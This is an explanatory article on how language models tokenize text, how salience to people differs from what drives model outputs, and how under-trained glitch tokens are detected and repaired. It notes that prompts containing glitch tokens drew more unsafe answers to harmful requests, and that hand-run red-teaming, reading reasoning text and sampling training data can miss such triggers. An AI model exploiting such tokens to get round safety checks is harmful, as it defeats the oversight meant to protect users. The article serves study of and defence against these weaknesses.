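# What people notice and what language models notice: differences in salience and what they mean for oversight

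## How language models read text, and what salience means

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, and it receives text as a sequence of numbers. In the sentence "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!", a person sees seven words, two of them stretched for effect, and an exclamation mark. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) receives thirteen numbers: 708, 39721, 1790, 436, 637, 81, 4628, 304, 78311, 24751, 420, 19367, 0. "Much", "in" and "this" take one number each, "rrrracing" takes four, and the exclamation mark is the 0 at the end.

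People do much of their checking of language models by reading users' prompts, training data and the models' outputs. This works well if the parts of a text that readers notice are also the parts that determine what the model does. They often are, but a word that a reader skips can reverse the model's answer, and removing a passage that an expert would call essential can have hardly any effect.

### From text to tokens

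The thirteen numbers stand for tokens, the units in which a model receives text. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a few bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using only tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

Most current tokenizers get that list from byte-pair encoding, or a close relative of it. It began in 1994 as a compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to translation, where a system with a fixed vocabulary had to cope with words that never occurred in its training data. The method starts from single characters. It counts which two neighbouring symbols occur together most often, joins that pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Zouhar, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding*, run it on a corpus of three words,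 "picked pickled pickles":

| After merging | (start) | p + i | c + k | pi + ck | e + d | pick + l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picked | p i c k e d | pi c k e d | pi ck e d | pick e d | pick ed | pick ed |
| pickled | p i c k l e d | pi c k l e d | pi ck l e d | pick l e d | pick l ed | pickl ed |
| pickles | p i c k l e s | pi c k l e s | pi ck l e s | pick l e s | pick l e s | pickl e s |
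| Symbols in all, with spaces | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

(When pairs tie, the program picks one of them. "I" and "c", for example, also appear side by side three times at the start.) The merges shorten the text from 22 symbols to 9, but they add five pieces to a vocabulary that began with eight letters and the space.

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. The word "picks", which is not in the corpus, becomes "pick" and "s". Similarly, "picked" becomes "pick" and "ed". But if the word is capitalized, and the vocabulary has a capital "P", the merge of "p" and "i" no longer applies, and neither do the merges that build on it. "Picked" therefore becomes "P", "i", "ck" and "ed". A reader sees the same word with one letter capitalized, while the model receives four tokens instead of two, and only "ed" is unchanged.

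The procedure doesn't use meaning or grammar, which is why "pickl" became a token. It also keeps tokens after all their occurrences have been merged into longer ones. "Pi" stays in the vocabulary although every "pi" in the corpus is now part of "pick", and Sennrich and colleagues give the real example of "safeguar", whose occurrences had all merged into "safeguard". Real vocabularies therefore contain some tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data, like the 13 byte values that *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) lists as impossible in valid text.

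Most open models now start from the 256 possible byte values, or fall back on bytes when nothing else fits, so they can encode any string. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). Spaces often create differences that readers do not see. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. In Llama 3.1, for example, "is" is token 285 without a space in front and token 374 with one (*ICL CIPHERS*, 2025). In Claude Fable 5.1, a space next to a run of digits is a separate token, according to the token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026).

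### From tokens to a prediction

The model uses a token's number only to look up its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The two versions of "is" have separate embeddings, so if they behave alike, it is because of training. A word split into several tokens needs more processing. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines this with words such as "table", which can be one token or "ta" plus "ble". In the second case, the network has to rebuild the word's meaning from parts that do not carry it.

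Embeddings start out the same whatever the context. Attention is the operation that brings the context in. For each position the model computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}$, a key vector $\mathbf{k}$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}$, and then mixes the values of the tokens so far:

$$\mathbf{o}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n\le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

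Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. For each $i$ the weights add up to one, so some tokens get weight even when no earlier token is useful. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and a model has many layers.

At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and a few thousand examples can be enough to raise accuracy sharply. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned four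 open models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from a question generator called CLADDER. The models started between 52% and 64% correct, where guessing gives about 50%. After 2,000 examples all four were above 80%, and after 16,000 above 94%. These scores don't show what the models learned, and other results from the same experiments, discussed below, raise concerns about that.

### What is salient to people

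Human salience is how readily a person notices part of a text or picture, remembers it or rates it as important. These responses can differ, as when a reader spots a spelling mistake at once but forgets it within a minute and considers it unimportant. An experimenter can test noticing by asking people to find a change, recall by asking questions after taking the page away, and importance by asking for a rating.

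Salience in whole documents can be measured indirectly, by looking at what people include in a summary. In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) use a collection of English texts with five summaries each, and score every person, thing or idea in a text by how many of the five mention it. About 84.5% score zero. The method is practical, but the scores reflect human judgment somewhat less than they seem to, because a model wrote four of the five summaries for most of the collection.

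*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) ran the same procedure on models alone. It had models write summaries of set lengths and checked which questions about the original text a reader could still answer from the summaries. The models were consistent and largely agreed with each other, but they matched people's judgments only weakly. The study measured what models select when asked to summarize, so it leaves open which parts of the input affect what a model computes when nobody has asked for a summary. That second kind of salience matters most for oversight.

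### Four ways to measure salience in a model

The easiest measure to compute is attention received, which is the average of the weights $\alpha$ that later positions give to a token, taken over positions and heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) computed this for 67 open models on 850 documents, also weighting each head by how much it writes. After removing the effect of position, it compared how the models ranked the parts of each text. A model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. So models from different laboratories, with different tokenizers, largely attend to the same places.

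An attention weight gives the share of a token's value vector that enters the sum. It does not give the length of that vector or its direction. The contribution of token $j$ to the internal state at position $i$, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define it, takes in all three:

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{o}_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(\mathbf{o}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

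(With several heads, each value vector first passes through another learned map.) Contributions add up to one, like attention weights, but can be negative. For example, with single numbers in place of vectors, if token A has weight 0.8 and value −0.1, and token B has weight 0.2 and value 2, the sum is −0.08 + 0.4 = 0.32. A has 80% of the attention but slightly lowers the sum, so its contribution is −0.08/0.32, or −25%, and B's is 125%.

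Many attention heads put surplus attention on the first token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions, or 44.9% when the first token was excluded. Even the higher figure is a reason not to treat attention as importance.

Surprisal is a different sort of quantity. It measures how unexpected a token was, given what came before it:

$$s(x_t)=-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

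With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Perplexity sums this up for a stretch of $T$ tokens. It is the exponential of the average surprisal, here in natural logarithms:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

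Suppose four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1024. Their surprisals are 1, 1, 2 and 10 bits, the average is 3.5, and the perplexity is $2^{3.5}$, about 11.3. (Any base gives the same perplexity if the logarithm and the exponential both use it.) Without the last token, the perplexity would be about 2.5. A single improbable token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text but have little effect on that of a long one.

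Surprisal is an appealing but unreliable way to compare people with models. People also slow down at unexpected words, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that different models give substantially different estimates and that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better. Surprisal is also barely related to salience when salience means being included in a summary. Lin and Zeldes found that the entities people (and models) put in summaries were only about 0.1 standard deviations higher in surprisal than the rest. In their regression, which controls for position, length and phrases nested inside other phrases, salient entities were slightly less surprising. They used a small version of GPT-2, so a current model might give different results, but an effect that changes sign with the controls is weak evidence of a link.

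A model's surprise, measured as perplexity, may spread to other tokens even when one word plainly decides a case. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four open models pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", labelled either correctly or the wrong way round, and measured where the perplexity changed. The pronouns accounted for more of the change than a typical token did, but not for all of it, and some fell on the full stop. In a task about ambiguous sentences, the decisive words sometimes accounted for the whole change.

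The last measure is the counterfactual effect: remove or replace part of the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. For a particular answer $y$ one can write

$$\Delta_k=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x\text{ without part }k)$$

or simply count how often the answer flips. This comes closest to what a reviewer wants to know, namely whether the model would have done the same thing without that word. But "without" has several meanings. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines influence by removal. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position and lets the token there take any value in the vocabulary. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) leaves the text alone and subtracts the token's contribution to the final scores. Deletion is the simplest, and it also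 damages the grammar, so that part of the effect may come from the damage. And it has a blind spot. If a text states the same fact twice, deleting either statement may change nothing, although deleting both would change everything.

The four measures are related, despite their disagreements. In a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Maiorca and colleagues compared the attention each token received with how much a tiny change to its embedding affected the model's outputs. The rank correlation was 0.534 for plain attention and 0.635 when they weighted attention by the length of the vectors. That is good enough for a rough map of a document, but not to rule out that a particular word matters. A tiny change to a word's embedding is also a milder intervention than removing the word.

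### Noticed by people, used by the model

Put human salience on one side and counterfactual effect on the other, and there are four combinations.

Some parts of a text are important both to people and for a language model's predictions. Lin and Zeldes placed the name of one entity from a document in front of each of its sentences and measured how predictable the sentence became. In a text about discrimination, they compared "Discrimination:" with "Psychologists:" in front of the same sentence. Adding an entity that all five summaries mentioned lowered the surprisal of the sentences by about 0.35 standard deviations, while adding one that no summary mentioned left it roughly unchanged. In a further version with tighter controls, the drop was 0.47. So the topic of a text helps the model predict the rest, even though the topic's own surprisal is unremarkable. Whether people and the model seem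 to agree on what is salient therefore depends on the measure used.

Other parts matter only to people. A CLADDER question sets out background conditions, says what causes what, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no answer. Anyone who has taken a course in causal inference would call the causal structure indispensable. Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the structure, separately and together, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the probabilities, without which nobody can calculate the answer. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

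The same experiments also showed the reverse. The researchers ran individual questions 100 times each on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a baseline, then removed one token at a time and ran each altered version 100 times. The model answered one question correctly every time, but was wrong nearly every time when "hard" was removed from "hard-working", which is part of a variable's name and has no bearing on the sum. On a second question, almost the same apart from its variable names, the model started at 8% correct, and removing any one of many inconsequential tokens raised that to nearly 100%. A reviewer could not have learned a rule from the first question that would have helped with the second.

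Their explanation is that the generator leaves patterns in its questions and that the models have learned them, probably because CLADDER data is all over the public internet. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using superficial features of the text, and the frontier models fell to between 48.6% and 52.2% on a similar benchmark from another source. Contamination of the training data is an inference, since nobody outside the companies can inspect that data. The brittleness was measured, but on one benchmark, and the striking single-token cases come from a handful of questions. Nobody tested what readers notice. The researchers judged what was "essential" and "incidental" based on the theory of causal inference.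 Ordinary readers would probably agree with them about "hard", but might also skim the causal structure.

The last category, "neither", covers the parts of a text that people pass over and whose removal doesn't change the model's output. Most reviewers would ignore these parts, and they would be right to for the question at hand. But a counterfactual effect is specific to one output in one context. A word that doesn't affect the answer to one arithmetic problem may affect the answer to the next, so the label "neither" applies only to the cases somebody has tested.

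### Oversight that depends on noticing

Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check a model's inputs, training data, behaviour and reasoning. Several common forms of it depend on somebody noticing something.

After a model misbehaves, a reviewer reading the prompt looks for the phrase that caused it. If the cause is a word like "hard", she will miss it or blame a more colourful phrase. Deleting tokens one at a time would find it, but the method Clarke and colleagues use takes 15,100 runs for a prompt of 150 tokens.

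People who check training data by reading a sample may also miss a harmful feature because few documents have it. If a fraction $f$ of the documents has the feature, and a reader recognises it with probability $q$ when it is present, the chance of catching at least one case in a sample of $n$ is $1-(1-fq)^n$. With one bad document in 100,000 and a perfect reader, a sample of 1,000 catches it about 1% of the time. A larger sample raises this chance unless $q$ is zero, meaning that the reader never recognises the feature.

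People who write tests vary the features they think might matter. CLADDER, for example, replaced nouns with nonsense words because models might lean on familiar ones, and found essentially no change in performance. A later survey of benchmark shortcuts, by another group, rated CLADDER among the least susceptible. Yet its questions still contained shortcut patterns, some of them in the order of the numbers, where a person has little reason to look. To check for patterns nobody suspects, test writers can train a simple classifier on the questions, which takes little compute, and see how well it does without any reasoning.

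Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave before release, has the same limit when people do it by hand. They try requests that seem tempting, threatening or sly to them, so they explore inputs a person would think of. Automated search doesn't favor such inputs, and it can find ones that look meaningless to a reader.

Finally, many models write step-by-step reasoning text before they answer. Because it is in ordinary language, it is the most inviting thing to read and the easiest to read too much into. A reviewer looks for the sentence where the decision is made. To test that sentence's counterfactual effect, meaning whether the answer depended on it, someone has to remove it and let the model continue from that point.

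## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries a model has hardly seen

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping tokens with similar embeddings in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer. Most groups made sense, but the token nearest the centre of a group was often unrelated to it, and the same strings kept turning up, including " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". (Leading spaces are part of the tokens.) A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT, which couldn't repeat the strings. It gave "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan" (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*).

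A version of GPT-3 called davinci-instruct-beta gave stranger replies. Some were evasions such as "I can't hear you", and others spelled out a different word letter by letter. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model replied "You're a jerk." The replies varied even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and the same prompt should therefore give the same text. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable and that rounding errors decided between them.

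They then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, and it got all but a few thousand right. They gave the ones it missed to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of them. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", for example, and "ignty" into "sovereignty".

One might think that the models were stumbling over anything that looks like gibberish. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), rules that out. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three open models a few examples of correct copying and then gave them a string to copy:

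| Model | English words | Random letters and digits | Anomalous tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 18 of 85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 43 of 85 |
| GPT-J | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 17 of 85 |

The tokenizer splits a string of random letters and digits into short pieces that appeared many times in the model's training data, but it encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token, number 43453. The number doesn't indicate which letters the token stands for, so the model can learn them only from training text that contains the token.

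### Why a vocabulary contains tokens that nobody uses

Developers usually build the tokenizer on one body of text and then train the model on another. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the text behind GPT-2's tokenizer included shop databases, game logs and Reddit threads that the more carefully selected training data left out. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex* gives the example of a Reddit forum whose members try to count to infinity. Several glitch tokens are the usernames of prominent counters. These names occurred often enough for the tokenizer to merge them into single tokens, but training sets often exclude the forum because its text is of little use. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* checks the explanation by counting how often each of GPT-2's tokens appears in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The rarest tokens overlap heavily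 with the known glitch tokens.

Better evidence comes from models that share a tokenizer but not their training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for under-trained tokens in 24 open models, using a test described below. These four have vocabularies of almost the same size:

| Model | Where its tokenizer comes from | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 |
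| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

In both cases, the model with the borrowed tokenizer has far more bad tokens than the model the tokenizer came from. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed bad token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models differ in other ways, but it is hard to see what else would produce this pattern.

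The merging procedure is another cause, even when the two bodies of text are identical. Byte-pair encoding keeps pieces like the earlier "pi" after merging them into something longer. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has a token "rastructure", which was an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full word occurs, so "rastructure" appears alone only in odd circumstances, such as a typing error or a misplaced line break.

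Very little text can create a glitch token. The makers of StarCoder2, a family of programming models, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its tokens to their source. Several long ones came from a single file showing how long a Java variable name can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a list of solutions to a word game. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, and limiting the influence of large code repositories would prevent many of them.

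Extending an existing vocabulary can also leave under-trained tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compares two ways of adding Estonian tokens to Llama 3. Taking the tokens from a separately built tokenizer left noticeably more under-trained tokens than continuing the original merging procedure on Estonian text.

### What training does to a neglected token

A model uses embeddings both for the tokens it receives and for its output. To score each vocabulary entry as a possible next token, it takes the dot product of its final internal state $\mathbf{h}$ and that entry's output embedding. Some models use one embedding table for both (the embeddings are "tied"), and others use two.

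At the output, each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. Training only ever lowers the scores of tokens that never come next, so their output embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that common training algorithms also push the predicted probability of rare tokens below their true frequency. These algorithms divide each adjustment by the recent size of such adjustments. When a rare token appears, the upward correction is large, so the algorithm divides it by a large number. It then divides the small downward corrections that follow by ever smaller numbers. In a simplified model with a typical setting, a token that appears in one training batch out of 20 ends up with less than 80% of its true probability, and a token that appears in one out of 200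 ends up with about 3% of it. These figures assume that tokens appear at regular intervals. Real tokens appear irregularly, which can make the underestimate worse.

This helps to explain why a model may fail to produce a token that it has just received. There is also a geometrical reason. Suppose a token's output embedding lies inside the cloud formed by the others, so that it is a weighted average of them, $\mathbf{e}=\sum_j w_j\mathbf{e}_j$, where the weights are positive and add up to one. Then its score is the same average of their scores:

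$$\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}=\sum_j w_j\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_j)\le\max_j\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_j$$

Some other token always scores at least as high as this one, whatever the internal state is, so at temperature 0 the model can never produce it except in a tie. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* tests this by feeding about three million random internal states into the output layer. Of 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others of the 133 weird tokens. In a control run with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times. The test doesn't explain the other 48 weird tokens, and real internal states are not random. But the result fits with ChatGPT's consistent answer of "distribute", since a token blocked in this way would always be outscored by the same neighbour.

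### Land and Bartolo's detection method

Tokens that a model rarely saw in training leave signs of this in their embeddings, so Land and Bartolo could search for them without running the model on each one. Their indicator depends on whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output or a separate table for each.

If the embeddings are tied, they start from a set $R$ of entries that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later. They average the output embeddings of these entries and calculate each token's cosine distance from the average:

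$$\mathbf{u}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\mathbf{e}_i,\qquad C_i=1-\frac{\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

The distance depends only on direction. If $\mathbf{u}$ is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) points the same way and has distance 0, while one at (4, −3) is at a right angle and has distance 1. Tokens with a small distance resemble the unused ones, so they may be glitch tokens.

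If there are two tables, they use the length of the input embedding, $\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert$. Training never corrects the input embedding of a token that is missing from the training text, but many training procedures apply weight decay, which shrinks all the numbers slightly at each step. The unused embedding therefore drifts towards zero.

The indicators only rank the tokens, so Land and Bartolo then test how the model behaves with the most suspicious 2%. They put each token into three prompts, one of which repeats it over and over after a short introduction, and measure the highest probability the model gives the token at the places where it should come next. This probability is high for an ordinary token. If it stays below 1% in all three prompts, they count the token as a confirmed glitch token.

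Usually, 5% to 50% of the tested tokens failed, or 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. The share of the vocabulary was lower for GPT-NeoX, at 0.02%, and higher for Qwen1.5 32B, at 1.6% (2,450 confirmed tokens out of 151,646).

OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the method against actual token counts. The indicators tracked how often a token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. The researchers also ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed. Testing only the 2% with the shortest embeddings would have found 175 of those (92%).

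Models whose embeddings are not public have to be tested another way. Land and Bartolo mixed suspicious tokens into a list and asked several of these models to put each item on its own line without changing it. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o miscopied many of the suspicious tokens. Afterwards they could not tell the original strings from their own incorrect copies, so asking such a model to check its work would not have helped.

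### Small embeddings, large embeddings

In GPT-2 small and GPT-J, the glitch tokens' embeddings were close to the average of all embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, they tended to be as far from that average as possible. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed that neglected tokens have small embeddings, but this was wrong for GPT-2 and GPT-J.

Differences in how developers trained their models explain much of the disagreement. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, searched 291 collections of open model files for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input embedding has a length below one millionth (about 1 is normal). They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embedding tables. None of the 101 models with tied embeddings, which use one table for both, had any, because corrections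 from the output side keep even unused embeddings at a normal size.

With two tables, one can calculate how far an unused embedding shrinks. If $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, its length after $T$ steps is

$$\lVert\mathbf{e}^{(T)}\rVert=\lVert\mathbf{e}^{(0)}\rVert\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)$$

For OLMoE, a model with public training data, the highest learning rate was 0.0004 and $\lambda$ was 0.1. At that rate, one step removes 0.004% of an embedding's length, and about 17,300 steps halve it. Over all of training, the formula predicts a value on the order of $10^{-12}$. Liu and colleagues found 251 near-zero embeddings in the finished model, 250 of them between 3.2 and 3.5 times $10^{-12}$. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data.

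If a model has two embedding tables and weight decay, embedding length is a good guide to which tokens never occur in training. It is much less reliable for tokens that occur occasionally. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* compares embedding length with estimated frequency in four models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the entries that were never used have a length of about 0.23. For the rest, the median length rises with frequency from 0.78 to 1.11, then falls to 1.05 for the most common tokens. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the median peaks at a lower frequency, reaching 0.96, and then falls to 0.79, so a very common token can have a shorter embedding than a rare one.

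OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model from 2025, is the most awkward case. It has the expected group of very short embeddings, but many of its longest embeddings belong to tokens one would also expect to be rare: fragments of Abkhaz, phrases from Chinese lottery advertising and the names of adult websites. These embeddings are nearly as long as those of "accordingly" and "code", the longest among English tokens. Weight decay should have shrunk these embeddings if the tokens were unused.

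GPT-5 has the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so the list from gpt-oss also points to GPT-5's weak spots. When asked in September 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". In a larger test, it tried four times to translate each of 49 Chinese tokens with very long embeddings and name the language. It was right all four times for 18 tokens and wrong all four times for slightly more. Claude 4, the control, was always right, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate.

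The 18 successes suggest that these tokens were not entirely absent from GPT-5's training data. Tokens that the models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where some of them occur in spam and in lists of phrases to block. The correlation was 0.448, which is consistent with GitHub being a source but doesn't establish it. A few occurrences could explain why a token's embedding did not shrink to almost nothing, but hardly why it became one of the longest, and some of the tokens that GPT-5 never recognised also have very long embeddings. Anyone who had searched gpt-oss only for short embeddings would have missed all of these tokens.

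### Testing every entry

The alternative is to skip the embeddings and test how the model behaves on every token in its vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten open models, using three tasks the same group had developed in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). The model has to repeat the token, spell it character by character and say how many characters it has. If the model fails any of the three tasks, the token counts as a glitch token.

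By this standard the numbers are much larger. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 of its 128,256 entries, or 17.17%, and Qwen3.8-27B on 29,451 of 248,320, or 11.86%. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that difference comes from the definition, since a model may know what a token means and still miscount its letters, as models also do with ordinary words. If only repetition counts, the totals fall to 11,733 for Llama and 16,884 for Qwen. Those totals are still large, but a single wrong copy counts as a failure here, whereas Land and Bartolo required the model to give the token a probability below 1% in every prompt. The 17.17% figure therefore does not measure the share of Llama's vocabulary that is under-trained.

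Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to repair bad tokens. Deleting the merge that creates a bad token, so that the model gets its parts instead, fixed 37% of the bad tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it broke so many good ones that the total number of bad tokens rose. For example, without "rastructure" the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure", which had worked well as one token and is now split into three pieces that the model handles badly.

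GlitchPatch replaces bad tokens in the tokenizer's output and leaves the tokenizer itself unchanged. For each bad token, it looks for other ways to build the same string from tokens that passed all three tests. It ranks these by how often their parts fail in additional tests, tries up to eight, and keeps the best one if it also passes a final check. The program then uses that replacement whenever the bad token appears in a prompt. It doesn't change "Infrastructure", because that is a different entry.

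GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across the ten models. Earlier methods change the model itself. *GlitchProber* (2024), which corrects values inside the network while it runs, reported an average repair rate of 50.06% on five older models but reached only 24.63% in the new comparison. GlitchEdit, which alters the embeddings, reached 58.39%, and GlitchCleaner, which trains a small add-on, reached 70.73%. The comparison comes from the GlitchPatch paper, whose team chose the settings for all four methods. GlitchPatch cannot repair about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly single bytes and other short units, because they cannot be composed from anything else within the length limit.

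### The same text on the screen

Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a name connected with a website icon library. If the prompt has "fort awesome" with a space, the tokenizer produces ordinary tokens and the model describes the icon library. Without the space, it becomes a single glitch token and the model describes a game about building forts. GlitchPatch gives the model different tokens for the same eleven letters, and the answer is about icons again.

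For a reviewer, the repair is more instructive than the error. It amounts to a test of counterfactual effect in which the text does not change at all. A person who compared the prompt before and after the repair would find no difference, because the fault is in the numbers that stand for the text. The wrong answer is no help either, since it is fluent and a game called Fort Awesome is easy to believe in. Nor would it help to look for strange strings. GPT-J copied random letters without a mistake, while the near-zero tokens in Liu and colleagues' survey include ordinary pieces of Telugu, Basque and Mongolian words. (Conversely, a strange reply does not prove that there is a glitch token. The prompt "see the below", which sets off odd behaviour in Claude Opus 5, is a different matter and comes up in the section on role labels.)

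In most everyday text the problem hardly matters. Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, and where GlitchPatch stepped in, it changed the result for only 7 of 489 questions. The share was higher, 7.6%, in a set of programming problems. Trouble arises when the exact string is important, as with product names, identifiers in code and database fields. To measure this, Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and built three tasks around them:

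| Task | Correct before repair | Correct after GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something with the token in its name | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence that contains the token | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete a function that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The table has no row for ordinary tokens, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the names being obscure. The improvement, however, comes from the change of tokens alone. The same change also improved results in a safety test, where three models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests containing a glitch token before the repair and 6.1% after it. A red-teamer who varies only the wording of a request would have no reason to suspect the tokenizer.

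Near-zero tokens can also disrupt further training. Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which combines attention with another way of carrying information forward, on Telugu text. In models of this type, a single near-zero token can cause a correction too large for the software to represent. The standard safeguard against oversized corrections then sets every correction for the batch to zero. This happened on about 20% of the training steps, without an error message.

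A vocabulary is finite, unlike the set of possible prompts, so a program can test every entry and mark the results without anyone having to guess which strings look suspicious. Three tests for each of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 entries come to about 745,000 short prompts. GlitchPatch's search for replacements took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours per model on eight data-centre chips. The list of replacements is valid for only one version of a model, so developers have to repeat the search after fine-tuning. Outsiders can run the repetition test on a closed model if they know its vocabulary.

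Developers can also avoid creating many of these tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that resembles the training data, preparing both the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, when the vocabulary is still easy to change. They also suggest capping how much any one document can add to a pair's count during merging, so that repetition within a single file of Java variable names is no longer enough to add tokens to the vocabulary.

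## Letters, digits and invisible characters

Glitch tokens are rare, but ordinary tokens also reach the model as numbers that don't show their spelling, whereas people see the characters themselves. This difference has led models to get wrong letters and digits that any reader can see. Models also receive characters that have no visible form, so people reading the same text don't see them.

### Letters that models miscount

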